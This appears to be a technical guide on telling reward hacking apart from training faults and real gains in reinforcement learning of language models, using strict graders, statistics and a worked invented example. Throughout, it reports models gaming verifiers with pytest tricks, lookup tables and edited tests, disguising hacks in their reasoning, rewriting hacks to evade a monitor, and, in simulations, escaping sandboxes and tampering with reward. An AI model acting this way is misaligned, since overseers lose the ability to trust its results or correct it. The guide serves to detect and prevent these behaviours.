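Time limits cause similar trouble when machines are busy. A correct program that takes eight seconds on an idle machine passes under a ten-second limit, but it may fail on a busy one. So reward can fall when the team increases the batch size and rise when another job on the same machines ends.

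A rollout that reaches the length limit before giving its answer is truncated and normally earns nothing. Suppose a model solves 80% of the problems on which it finishes. If its answers get longer and the share of unfinished rollouts rises from 20% to 50%, reward falls from 0.64 to 0.40. Raising the limit reverses the fall, so reward jumps. Khatri and colleagues reduce the problem by inserting a phrase that ends the reasoning early enough for the model to write its answer. Teams should log the share of rollouts that reach the limit, especially because longer rollouts can also worsen the mismatch.

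### Shapes that faults can and cannot imitate

| Fault | Usual effect on training reward | Most useful test |
|---|---|---|
| Training-inference mismatch | Rises, then stalls or collapses | Log the mismatch |
| Too few tasks per batch | Brief spikes in both directions | Average over steps or use held-out tasks |
| Changed task mix | Lasting step at a change of data | Plot reward by task source |
| Grader that passes everything | Rise within one step, sometimes a split | Score stored rollouts again |
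| Grader that fails everything | Drop within one step, sometimes a split | Score stored rollouts again |
| Truncated answers | Low ceiling, or a fall as answers lengthen | Log how many rollouts reach the limit |

Training faults can make reward rise suddenly, rise and then fall, or split. On a fixed mix of tasks, they rarely make reward climb smoothly over tens of steps to near the ceiling and stay there. Hacks and real skills both produce that shape.

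Reward hacking rarely makes training reward collapse, because training reinforces a hack for as long as it earns reward. Attempts to hack can become less frequent and then return, as in Wu and Tang's runs, but once a hack works, reward usually stays high. A collapse is therefore better evidence of mismatch or another instability than of cheating, unless someone fixed the verifier during the run. Held-out scores from a strict grader also help distinguish the two, because mismatch lowers them along with training reward, while a hack can lower them as training reward rises.

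### Four tests

**Rescoring stored rollouts** takes the least compute of these tests because it needs no training. The test runs a few hundred saved rollouts from before and after the change through the current verifier on idle machines, then compares the results with the original rewards. It should also include an empty answer, a known correct answer and a known wrong one. With an exact checker, every score should match. If none of 300 scores changes, the share of unstable grades is probably below 1%. Matching scores don't rule out hacking, because a working hack will pass again.

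It helps to plot reward separately for each task source, using the same sources and scale throughout and marking every change of data, software, length limit or time limit. If mean reward steps up while the curve for each source stays flat, the mix of sources changed. If only one source rises, the next step is to read its rollouts and check its verifier.

To log the mismatch, a team can record the sampler's probability for each token as it writes the token, then compute the trainer's probability with the same weights before the update. They can plot the mean and maximum difference between the two, along with the standard deviation of ρ. Dong and colleagues found that the mismatch grew before other common measures, such as update size, changed. Zhang and colleagues saw it grow only as accuracy collapsed, so it may not always give early warning.

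For systems that use outdated weights, the *effective sample size* is also useful. It is the fraction of the sampled tokens that still carry information after weighting:

ESS = (Σw)² / (n · Σw²)

Here w is the importance weight of each of n tokens. If 99 tokens have a weight of 1 and one has 13, the ESS is 0.47. In one experiment by Li and colleagues, importance sampling began to fail at step 11, when the ESS fell below one half. Their method updates the sampler's weights at that point.

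**Rerunning with another seed** from a checkpoint saved before the change, with everything else the same, can help show whether the cause is systematic. If the jump or collapse doesn't recur, chance or a temporary fault is a likely cause, but this doesn't rule out hacking, which can start later by chance. If it recurs, the cause is systematic, but it could still be an exploit, a real skill or mismatch. Dong and colleagues found that returning to an earlier checkpoint or changing the training data did not prevent collapse in their model.

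A second rerun can separate these explanations by changing only the suspected fault. If the reward collapsed, the team can raise the sampler's precision. Qi and colleagues found that 32-bit sampling made BF16 training fully stable but was nearly three times slower. That slowdown is acceptable for a short diagnostic run. If a jump recurs when the stored rollouts keep their scores, the mix of tasks is fixed, and the mismatch is small, then the remaining explanations are an exploit and a real gain.

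## Grading the same work independently

After a team has ruled out training faults, it still has to check whether the accepted rollouts are correct. The most direct way is to grade them again with a *strict grader*, a check that is harder to fool than the training verifier and is never used in training. This can be a much larger set of hidden tests for code, or a panel of stronger judges for open-ended answers. The second grade provides outside information that Moya and colleagues proved the training record lacks.

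### Four scores for one model

A team learns most by applying both graders to the training tasks and to a held-out set of similar difficulty. This gives four scores for each version of the model. The table shows three patterns a team might find when training reward has reached 0.85.

| Likely explanation | Training tasks, verifier | Training tasks, strict grader | Held-out tasks, verifier | Held-out tasks, strict grader |
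|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier errors | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| Overfitting | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Real gain, or contamination of both sets | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

In the verifier-error pattern, the graders' scores differ by 0.35 on both the training and held-out tasks. Whatever earns the undeserved reward also works on tasks the model never trained on, as a broad exploit would. A team that used only the training verifier to measure held-out reward would see 0.83 and wrongly conclude that the model had learned the task.

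In the overfitting pattern, the graders agree, so the accepted rollouts are correct. But the model does much worse on new tasks, probably because it has memorised answers or learned methods that suit only the training tasks. If all four scores are high, the model can do both sets of tasks. But if both sets came from old public benchmarks, the model may have seen the answers in pretraining, and only fresh problems can rule that out.

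The scores also split training reward into three parts:

training reward = held-out strict score + overfitting gap + verifier gap

The overfitting gap is the strict score on training tasks minus the strict score on held-out tasks. The verifier gap is the verifier's score on training tasks minus the strict score on the same tasks. The verifier's score on training tasks therefore equals the strict score on held-out tasks plus the overfitting gap plus the verifier gap. For the verifier-error pattern, 0.85 = 0.48 + 0.02 + 0.35. For the overfitting pattern, 0.85 = 0.54 + 0.30 + 0.01.

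If the verifier gap is 0.25 on the training tasks (0.85 versus 0.60) but only 0.05 on the held-out ones (0.55 versus 0.50), the model is probably using something specific to the training tasks, such as the expected outputs of particular tests.

The team should measure the same four scores on the starting model. If it already scored 0.25 lower on the held-out tasks before training, those tasks are harder, and that difference accounts for most of an apparent overfitting gap of 0.30. Sampling settings also need to match. Khalifa and colleagues found that one of their trained models cheated in 96.3% of answers when it always chose the most likely next token, and in 85.0% when it sampled tokens in proportion to their probabilities.

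*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a run that resembles the overfitting pattern. The model learned to write code for Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. Over about 13 passes through the training tasks, its training reward kept improving while its validation reward fell behind.

In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), training reward and the held-out score rose together. Training reward included partial credit, but the held-out score, measured every five steps, counted only code that passed verification in full. In one run, where the model repaired annotations that help prove a program correct, the held-out score rose from 3.1% to 68.8%, which partial credit alone could not have produced.

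### Countdown-Code

Some researchers have built tasks with an exact or nearly exact second grade, so they can watch the verifier gap develop during training. In Countdown-Code, an arithmetic puzzle by Khalifa and colleagues, a model can cheat by editing the target or the test. The true score ignores these edits and checks the model's expression against the original numbers and target.

The researchers trained eight models directly, and in other runs they first fine-tuned the models on 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. They kept only solutions that passed the test, but about 1.2% of these cheated. Several models that had not cheated before learned to do so within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model eventually cheated in nearly all its answers. When the researchers used the true score to remove the cheating examples before fine-tuning, cheating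 stayed near zero and the true score rose to about 0.78. A strict grader is therefore also useful once before training, to check any example solutions that a weaker verifier has selected.

When cheating began, the true score stopped rising in two models and dropped in two others. A flat strict score while the training reward rises therefore deserves the same attention as a falling one.

The models also cheated in different ways. A three-billion-parameter model trained only with reinforcement learning changed the target number to one it could reach, while the fine-tuned seven-billion-parameter model rewrote the test. The true score revealed both cheats because it was based on the original puzzle. A strict grader that read the target from the returned file would have missed the changed target.

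### Leaky and strict evaluators

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, built two evaluators for the same programming-contest problems. The leaky one runs the model's files with pytest, a standard Python testing tool. A submission can fool it in three ways:

- It can end the program with a success code before any test fails.
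- It can return an object that counts as equal to everything.
- It can include a configuration file that makes pytest report failures as passes.

The strict evaluator calls the model's function directly in a separate process and compares the outputs as text, which blocks all three tricks. Hu and colleagues trained four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on 1,461 hard problems for 500 steps. They used the leaky evaluator for reward and the strict one only for auditing.

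When the prompt described the three tricks, the leaky pass rate rose in all four models while the strict pass rate stayed near zero. Telling the models not to cheat delayed and reduced the cheating but did not stop it. In a second experiment, the prompt did not mention cheating, but the models had read about the testing environment in synthetic documents earlier in training. The leaky pass rate again rose above the strict one in all four models, and the three tricks explained most of the gap.

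The strict evaluator used the same test inputs as the leaky one, so programs that hard-coded the expected answers passed both. The two Qwen models passed the strict evaluator on some problems, but mostly with such programs. A strict grader for code needs different test inputs as well as a safer way of running the program.

Hu and colleagues counted a submission as a confirmed hack only if it passed the leaky evaluator, failed the strict one and contained code for one of the three tricks. They then read 400 submissions that met this rule, and all 400 were hacks. The rule therefore seldom flags a legitimate program, but this check doesn't measure how many hacks the rule misses. Reading the models' written reasoning would have been a poor substitute, because in the second experiment it hid or disguised about 30% of the confirmed hacks by the Qwen models and nearly all of those by the Gemma and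 Llama models.

### Labels instead of rules

A strict grader can need few resources if the task has a structure that honest answers follow. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) used puzzles that describe several trains and show which ones go east. The model has to state a rule that explains the directions, for example that trains with a red car go east. The verifier checks only whether the answer gives each train the right direction, so a model can skip the rule and list the eastbound trains by name.

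The strict grader scores the same answer on a copy of the puzzle in which every train and car has a new name. A real rule still works because the colours and other properties have not changed, but an answer that only lists names fails. This check needs no new problems and no second answer from the model.

Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps, with a maximum reward of 10. In the copy trained with the ordinary verifier, the verifier's score and the strict score rose together until about step 250. The verifier's score then kept climbing while the strict score levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points by the end. The other copy earned its reward from the renamed puzzles, and its gap stayed near zero throughout. This is one pair of runs on one kind of puzzle, but the runs differed only in the verifier, so it is good evidence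 that the verifier caused the gap.

The researchers also tested released models on 1,000 puzzles. OLMo-3 32B never gave an answer that listed labels and passed only the ordinary verifier, but OLMo-3.1 32B, which had more reinforcement learning, did so 13 times. A verifier gap can therefore appear late in a run even if early checks find none.

### Seven weakened verifiers and an exact score

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) makes the widest comparison of verifier errors. It uses software access rules, which allow or block an action depending on ten features such as the tool, the user's role and earlier violations. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can work out exactly which ones determine each decision. A four-billion-parameter model had to explain decisions by citing features, and its true score was high if it cited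 those that mattered and left out the rest.

Before reinforcement learning, the model scored 0.731 on held-out rules. After 150 steps with the true score as reward, it reached 0.838 in one run and 0.905 in another. The researchers then weakened the verifier in seven ways and trained against each version, while the exact verifier scored every rollout in the background. The table gives an example of each of the four patterns they found.

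| Pattern | Flaw in the verifier | Verifier's score at the end of training | True score on held-out rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | No penalty for irrelevant features | 1.000 | 0.667 |
| Stalled learning | Checks only the word "allow" or "block" | 1.000 | 0.714 |
| Dilution | Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.515 | 0.678 |
| No harm | Uses access rules with one rule missing | 0.619 | 0.875 |

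*Padding* is reward hacking. The model learned to cite about eight features when three were enough to settle the decision, because a longer list could raise its reward but never lower it.

In the stalled run, nearly every rollout had the right decision word from the start, so the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 steps. The reward curve would look like early saturation, but the cause would be neither reward hacking nor learning.

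Random errors mostly weakened the learning signal. The true score still reached 0.821 when the verifier misread 5% of features, but only 0.641 when it misread 30%. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* reports a milder effect on school mathematics. Randomly flipping 10% of the verifier's decisions barely changed accuracy after 60 steps (51.6% compared with 51.7%), and flipping 30% lowered it to 48.1% in one run and 50.1% in another. Rewarding format alone did more damage. The model reached a format rate of 97%, but its accuracy rose only a third as much as with the exact verifier.

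The verifier with a missing rule scored the model far below its true level, yet the model ended up as good as those trained on the true score. The verifier's scores were inaccurate, but they mostly ranked pairs of explanations correctly, and GRPO-style updates depend on comparisons within a group. So the size of a verifier gap does not measure how much the verifier harms training. How the strict score changes during training is a better guide, and the gap helps explain those changes.

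Arunkumar and colleagues could predict these patterns before training from the *selection error*, the chance that a verifier prefers the worse of two explanations, counting a tie as half an error. It was 0.50, no better than chance, for the verifier that read only the decision word. It was 0.21 for the one that ignored padding, and 0.03 to 0.05 for one that only confused similar features, which did little or no harm. The direction of the errors also mattered. A verifier that rewarded only complete coverage and the one that misread 15% of features had about the same selection error (0.13 and 0.14), but the first overrated explanations, which led to padding, and the second underrated them, which led to dilution.

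A team can compute the selection error for its own verifier by grading the starting model's rollouts twice, once with the verifier and once independently. If a pass/fail verifier accepts all correct rollouts and 20% of wrong ones, a correct and a wrong rollout tie 20% of the time. Each tie counts as half an error, so the selection error is 0.10.

Training with the verifier that ignored padding did 0.218 worse than training on the true score in the first set-up. It also did worse in all ten runs on a second set-up, but only by 0.017 to 0.096, and the researchers could not explain why the two set-ups differed. They trained no model larger than four billion parameters, and the exact score exists only because access rules are so simple.

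### When the strict grader is wrong

Strict graders make mistakes in both directions. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), a study of automatic code checking, dropped two programming problems because their own reference solutions failed the hidden tests. An audit described in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) flagged 200 tasks in a benchmark for coding agents. Among other faults, it looked for tests that require names, files or behaviour the instructions never mention. A correct program can fail such a test and look like a hack.

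Comparing two graders' overall pass rates can hide their disagreements, because errors in opposite directions can cancel. *CodeAssay* (2026) audited the tests for a set of coding tasks and then regraded 1,890 programs. The new tests changed 170 verdicts, or 9.0%. Of these, 83 went from pass to fail and 87 from fail to pass, so the overall pass rate rose by only 0.2 points.

It is better to count two kinds of disagreement separately. Let b be the share of rollouts that only the training verifier accepts, and c the share that only the strict grader accepts. The verifier gap is b − c. Hacks are part of b, but so are correct programs that the strict grader wrongly rejects. Rollouts in c may be correct work that the verifier wrongly rejects, or incorrect work that the strict grader accepts.

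Auditing a sample from b gives a better estimate of the hack rate than the gap between b and c. Suppose b is 0.38 and c is 0.03, so the gap is 0.35. If someone reads 40 random rollouts from b and finds that 30 are really wrong, the estimated hack rate is 0.75 × 0.38, or about 0.29, with a margin of roughly 0.05 either way.

Audits can also overcount wrong code. When Zhang examined every accepted program that failed the extra tests, the first set of rules classed 68.8% of them as wrong code. Human review then found more faulty tests and other harmless causes, which lowered the figure to 59.9% and then to 47.6%.

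Even an exact grader can hide a hack if it combines several measures into one number. Arunkumar and colleagues tested their padding model on real access policies that it had not trained on. It had the highest combined score, 0.779, because it cited nearly every feature and so rarely missed one that mattered. But its precision, the share of cited features that mattered, tied for the lowest. A team should record each measure as well as the combined score.

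### Gaps without an exploit

EleutherAI found that tests with poor coverage accept honest mistakes, so a verifier gap can exist even when the model isn't exploiting the tests. These mistakes still count as hacks, but they call for better tests and don't mean that the model has learned a trick that will spread. In an example from Khalifa and colleagues, a program sorts a list and limits the difference between neighbouring elements, as the problem asks, but doesn't ensure that the first element is 1. It passes the three visible tests and fails hidden ones.

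Human programmers produce such gaps too. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) examined 20,375 human submissions to the programming-contest site AtCoder that had passed the official tests. One automatic auditor found bugs in 589 of them (2.9%), and five auditors together found bugs in 906 (4.4%). A gap of a few points is therefore normal even when nobody is training against the tests.

When a model has found an exploit, the share of accepted programs that fail the extra tests tends to grow, and those programs tend to repeat the same code. Honest mistakes usually don't show this pattern. In Zhang's runs, the share was flat from the start, and it did not grow in 800-step follow-up runs with two other models. On the task with the most lasting errors, all 55 programs confirmed as wrong were different from one another.

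The errors were also concentrated in tasks whose tests had looked weak before training, where 45.9% of accepted rollouts failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks. About half of these failures came from 18 of the 250 tasks. A team with a stable gap may be able to close much of it by repairing a few test suites, although some of the faults will be in the strict tests.

### How large a gap exceeds sampling noise

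Since a gap may exist before training, the useful quantity is its change. For each of N held-out tasks, let d be the verifier's pass rate minus the strict grader's pass rate on the same rollouts. Let D be the value of d now minus its value for the starting model. The change in the gap exceeds sampling noise if

mean(D) > 3 · sd(D) / √N

where sd(D) is the standard deviation of D across tasks. The multiplier is 3 instead of the usual 2 because a team checks many times. With 20 checks, a threshold of 2 would give at least one false alarm in either direction in more than half of all runs if the checks were independent, while a threshold of 3 would give one in about 5%.

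For example, a team grades one rollout from the starting model and one from the current model on each of 300 tasks. On 30 tasks, the graders agreed about the starting model's rollout but only the verifier accepts the current one, so D is 1. D is −1 on nine tasks and 0 on the rest. The mean of D is 21/300 = 0.07 and its standard deviation is 0.35, so the threshold is 3 × 0.35/√300 = 0.06. The mean is above the threshold, so the gap has grown by more than chance would explain. With 100 tasks and the same proportions, the threshold would be 0.11, and the same growth could be noise.

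If the real change equaled the threshold, the measured change would exceed it only half the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a growth of 0.05 with the same standard deviation, the team needs about 720 tasks.

Extra rollouts on the same tasks help much less than extra tasks, because a weak test suite keeps accepting the same wrong programs. The 47.6% in Zhang's audit came from 2,821 accepted programs. If those programs had been independent, the margin of error would have been about 2 points. But errors cluster by task, and accounting for that gave a 95% interval of 36.4% to 60.5%. The formula therefore treats each task as one observation, however many rollouts it has.

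### How often to grade

Hu and colleagues ran both evaluators on 163 held-out problems every 25 steps. Mahmoud and colleagues ran their panel of judges at the same interval, on 300 prompts per subject. Whether that is often enough depends on how fast a hack could spread. By the logistic formula, a hack that spreads as fast as Prime Intellect's planted words goes from 5% to 50% of rollouts in 12 steps, while one that spreads as fast as the LeetCode exploit takes 37. Checking every 25 steps would usually catch the slower hack before it reached 50%, but could miss the faster one until it was in nearly all rollouts.

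Running one rollout on each of 300 held-out tasks every 25 steps adds about 2% to the sampling in a run that uses 512 rollouts per step. Grading saved training rollouts needs no extra sampling.

Strict grading can take far more computation. Running about a hundred extra tests per task, as Zhang did, is still practical for short programs. But the judge panel of Mahmoud and colleagues needs three calls to leading models for each rubric criterion, which means more than 23,000 calls to check 300 prompts with about 26 criteria each. The judges are also imperfect, since they agreed with human graders only about as well as human graders agree with one another.

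A team that lacks the resources to run the strict grader at every check can run it occasionally and save rollouts and model versions at the checks in between. If reward then jumps, the team can run the strict grader on the saved work from just before and just after the jump.

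## Judging an anomalous run step by step

Strict grading takes more resources than most other checks, so it should come late in an investigation. A team can start with its logs, then read some rollouts, compare the run with the baselines it recorded before training, and only then grade independently. It may learn enough to stop after any of these steps.

In this invented example, a team trains a model on programming tasks with a pass/fail reward, using 32 tasks and 16 rollouts per task at each step. Reward stays near 0.30 for 400 steps, climbs to 0.72 by step 430 and stays there. The team pauses the run at step 450. The team had saved every rollout, and a checkpoint (a copy of the model) every 50 steps.

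### The odds before any check

Call a run "hacked" if hacks make up at least 5% of its accepted rollouts. Suppose that one in five of the team's runs is hacked, and that a jump this steep appears in 60% of hacked runs and 15% of honest ones. Bayes' rule then gives

P(hacked | jump) = (0.2 × 0.60) / (0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.15) = 0.12 / 0.24 = 0.5

These inputs are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on them. If such jumps appeared in 30% of honest runs, the probability would be 0.33. The jump in this example is a good reason to investigate the run but not to discard it.

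### Looking for a change in tasks or software

The only relevant entry in the team's change log is from step 395, when someone raised the length limit from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens. The share of unfinished rollouts then fell from 10% to 4%. Before the change, a third of finished rollouts passed (0.30 / 0.90). At the same pass rate, the new limit would raise reward from 0.30 to 0.32, only 0.02 of the 0.42 rise.

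The team then rescores 300 stored rollouts with the verifier, and every score matches the original. The gap between the sampler's and the trainer's probabilities hasn't grown. The mix of tasks is also the same, with 60% from source A and 40% from source B. But reward has risen from 0.30 to 0.98 on source A and only from 0.30 to 0.33 on source B. The overall reward is 0.6 × 0.98 + 0.4 × 0.33 = 0.72, so nearly all of the rise comes from source A.

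These checks take little compute and can change the estimated probability of hacking. Suppose changes in tasks or software caused two thirds of the jumps in the team's honest runs and none in its hacked runs. Ruling out those causes lowers the jump rate for honest runs from 15% to 5% and raises the probability of hacking to 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.04) = 0.75.

Even if the changes in the log had accounted for the whole jump, the team should have read a few rollouts, because hacking can begin around the time the tasks change.

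### Reading accepted rollouts from before and after

If a fraction q of accepted rollouts are hacks, the number a team must read to have a 95% chance of finding at least one is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q)

rounded up to a whole number.

| Hacks among accepted rollouts | Rollouts to read |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

How many rollouts to read depends on the question. If hacks caused the entire rise in the invented run, they would make up 0.42 / 0.72 = 58% of accepted rollouts, and reading four would probably be enough to find one. Ten correct rollouts in a row would almost rule that out. The larger samples are for finding a hack that is still rare but might spread.

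A clean sample also lowers the probability of hacking. If 5% of a run's accepted rollouts are hacks, a sample of 59 will contain none only 5% of the time. Starting from a probability of 0.75, or odds of 3 to 1, reading 59 clean rollouts would lower the probability of hacking to about 13%, while reading ten would lower it only to 64%.

The formula assumes independent draws, but rollouts on the same task often contain nearly the same program. The team therefore samples only one accepted rollout per task, across several neighbouring steps. It reads 60 from steps 380 to 400 and 60 from steps 430 to 450, which takes ten hours at five minutes per rollout.

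In the earlier sample, the readers find two wrong programs that the verifier accepted. One contains an honest mistake, and the other uses a lookup table that returns the expected output for each test input. In the later sample, 21 programs contain such a table, nine are too convoluted to judge, and 30 look correct. All 21 tables come from source A, where the prompts show the tests. Hacks are therefore between 35% and 50% of accepted rollouts, which gives a hack rate between 0.25 and 0.36. Between 0.36 and 0.47 of all rollouts would then be correct.

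Reading can also turn up oddities that no verifier checks for. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that, during training, the company's model Claude Mythos Preview began writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had probably picked up the habit in environments whose prompts did mention one. The model also gamed an honesty reward by piling on disclaimers.

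### When the written reasoning looks innocent

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a model may openly plan to copy the expected outputs. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found that a second model could catch far more hacking by reading this reasoning than from actions and outputs alone. But when they trained agents heavily to avoid signs of hacking in their reasoning, the agents learned to hide their intent and kept hacking.

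Google saw a similar effect after accidentally applying a penalty for shortcuts to a model's reasoning, as Dragan and Popa (2026) report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. The analysis used a small run that was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the reward no longer depended on the reasoning, so the penalty probably caused the decline in mentions.

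The share of hacks that go unmentioned affects how many rollouts a team must read. Suppose that 5% of accepted rollouts are hacks and the readers look only for admissions. If 11.2% of hacks go unmentioned, they need to read 66 accepted rollouts for a 95% chance of finding an admission. If 36.4% go unmentioned, they need to read 93. A more serious problem is that the hacks they miss may be of a different kind from the ones they find.

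Before relying on the reasoning, a team should check that no part of the reward has access to it. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) discloses that a technical error gave reward code access to the reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's training episodes, all in three kinds of task.

TRACE, the score from *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* for how early the reasoning suffices to earn the reward, doesn't depend on what the reasoning admits. Computing it takes four steps:

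1. Cut a rollout's reasoning at several points, such as after 25%, 50% and 75% of its length.
2. Make the model answer immediately at each point. On mathematics problems, the researchers sampled five answers.
3. Average the reward at each point and plot it against the share of the reasoning used.
4. Take the area under the curve as the score, and compare it with the starting model's average score.

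An honest rollout might earn average rewards of 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 1 after 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its reasoning, so the area under its reward curve is about 0.28. A rollout that copies a leaked answer might earn 0.6 with no reasoning and 1 at every later point, for an area of 0.95.

In one of the mathematics experiments, the prompt contained the answer disguised as a problem number. TRACE scored near 1.0 on a measure that penalizes both missed hacks and false alarms, while a 72-billion-parameter model that read the reasoning levelled off near 0.7. On code, TRACE scored about 0.6 and a smaller model that read the reasoning scored below 0.1. TRACE also worked when the verifier accepted any negative number. The model being trained reasoned normally and then put a minus sign in front of its answer, so its reasoning contained almost nothing suspicious.

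TRACE needs written reasoning and assumes that the starting model doesn't hack, which is not always true. A model may also be able to answer early because it has memorised the answer or become very good at the task, so a high score needs a second check.

In the invented run, the nine unclear programs score 0.85 on average, compared with 0.35 for the starting model. The team treats them as probable hacks until it can grade them.

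### Using another model to read the rest

No team can read every rollout, so large developers use AI monitors. Liu and Hu (2026), who compiled information about reward hacking from Anthropic's model documentation, write that the current best model usually monitors the training of the next one.

Anthropic tested the monitor for Mythos Preview on a varied set of realistic hacks. It detected about 90% of them often enough that they would have been rated a severe issue had they appeared in training. The hacks it missed included answers that completed only the graded part of a task, and a wrong answer stated confidently enough for an AI grader to accept. The monitor also mistook one attempted hack for inefficient tool use.

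Anthropic then had Mythos Preview rewrite detectable hacks to be harder to spot. A single attempt lowered detection rates by 1% to 60%, but every hack stayed above the threshold for a severe issue. When the model could make up to 50 edits and see the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the hacks fell below that threshold. Anthropic considers this test unrealistically hard because it doesn't train against the monitor.

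The monitor caught 90% of the hacks it was tested on, but Anthropic already knew about all of those hacks. A team with a monitor should therefore read the rollouts the monitor flags and a random sample of the rest.

### Comparing with the recorded baselines

The team measured two baselines before the run. The starting model's pass@64, after an audit, was 0.55, so a training reward of 0.72 is 0.17 above that ceiling. The team's five reference runs give an expected held-out pass rate of 0.31 to 0.39 at step 450. The current model's held-out pass rate, scored by the training verifier, is 0.70.

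The readers put the share of correct rollouts between 0.36 and 0.47. The lower figure is inside the band and the upper one is well above it, which is another reason to suspect that the nine unclear programs are hacks, although training and held-out tasks can differ in difficulty.

Once the team has counted the jump, it should not raise the odds of hacking again for the gap between the run and its expected curve. A run that gains 0.42 in 30 steps will almost always leave its expected band, so the jump and the gap are nearly the same observation, and counting both would overstate the case for hacking. Reaching the ceiling adds more evidence than the gap does, because many jumps stay below it.

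This comparison takes little compute only if the team measured the baselines in advance. Otherwise the team has to sample the starting model now, which can use as much compute as a hundred or more training steps.

### Grading independently

The team writes new test inputs for the strict grader, because a lookup table would pass the old ones. It first regrades the 60 programs from the later sample. The strict grader rejects 32 of them: the 21 with lookup tables, the nine unclear ones and two that the readers had thought correct. One of those two is correct and failed only because a new test was faulty. That leaves 31 hacks, or 52% of accepted rollouts, for a hack rate of about 0.37. The remaining 0.35 of the pass rate is correct work. With only 60 programs, both figures have a margin of error of about 0.09.

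The team then runs the checkpoints from steps 400 and 450 on 300 held-out tasks, with one rollout per task.

| | Step 400 | Step 450 |
|---|---|---|
| Training verifier | 0.31 | 0.70 |
| Strict grader | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| Gap | 0.02 | 0.37 |

The gap has grown by 0.35. The standard deviation of the change across tasks is 0.50, so the threshold for sampling noise is 3 × 0.50 / √300 = 0.09, far below the growth. The strict score rose by 0.04, which could easily be chance with 300 tasks. The model has therefore learned little or nothing new about programming since step 400, and almost all of the jump is hacking.

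### Continuing, repairing or going back

| What the checks found | Decision |
|---|---|
| The strict score rose with reward | Continue |
| New tasks or a new length limit explain the rise | Continue, and mark the change on the reward curve |
| The grader broke | Fix it and return to a checkpoint from before the fault |
| The sampler and trainer disagree more and more | Fix the mismatch and return to a checkpoint from before it grew |
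| A few weak tests accept wrong programs at a steady rate | Repair or remove those tasks and continue |
| One exploit is spreading across tasks | Repair the tasks and return to a checkpoint from before it spread |

The invented run fits the last row, so the team has to choose a checkpoint. They search the saved rollouts and find lookup tables in 1% at step 400 and 0.2% at step 350. Returning to step 400 would discard 50 steps, or 25,600 rollouts. Returning to step 350 would discard twice as many, but the team chooses it because the hack is five times rarer there. Without a repair, the hack would probably take over again.

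It could instead repair the tests and continue from step 450. Lookup tables would then earn no reward, and training would push the model away from them. But the model might have learned a more general habit of looking for flaws in the grading, and cheating learned on one task can carry over to others.

Anthropic tested how far such habits can spread by training a large model on 80 real environments that earlier models had hacked or that reviewers had found hackable. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did nothing as severe. The experiment deliberately concentrated flawed environments, so one exploit in an ordinary run would probably do much less damage.

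When Anthropic found the notes to "the reviewer" in February 2026, it discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training, resumed from a checkpoint from before the behaviour began, and changed the environments so that the model would not learn it again. The evidence Anthropic describes came from the model's text, not from the shape of a reward curve.

Repairs take longer when many environments have flaws. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them, so in April it froze all changes to them for about a month. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems including reward hacks, broken tasks and faulty settings, and reinstated them only after fixing them. Broken tasks matter because Anthropic has found that environments a model can solve only by cheating contribute disproportionately to misaligned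 behaviour.

Reviewers can also wrongly dismiss a monitor's correct flags as false positives. Anthropic found that this had sometimes happened, leaving flawed environments in training for longer than they should have been. If a monitor catches 90% of flawed environments and reviewers wrongly dismiss a fifth of its correct flags, only 72% get fixed. Anthropic is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag. A smaller team could require reviewers to read several accepted rollouts from the environment before dismissing a flag, or ask someone other than the environment's author to decide.

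Before restarting the invented run, the team adds hidden tests with new inputs to every task in source A and regrades the stored rollouts from steps 430 to 450. The rollouts' average reward falls from 0.72 to 0.36, close to the 0.35 that the audit estimated to be correct. A result of 0.50 would have pointed to a second flaw. The team resumes training from step 350, counting lookup tables at every step and running the strict grader every 25 steps.
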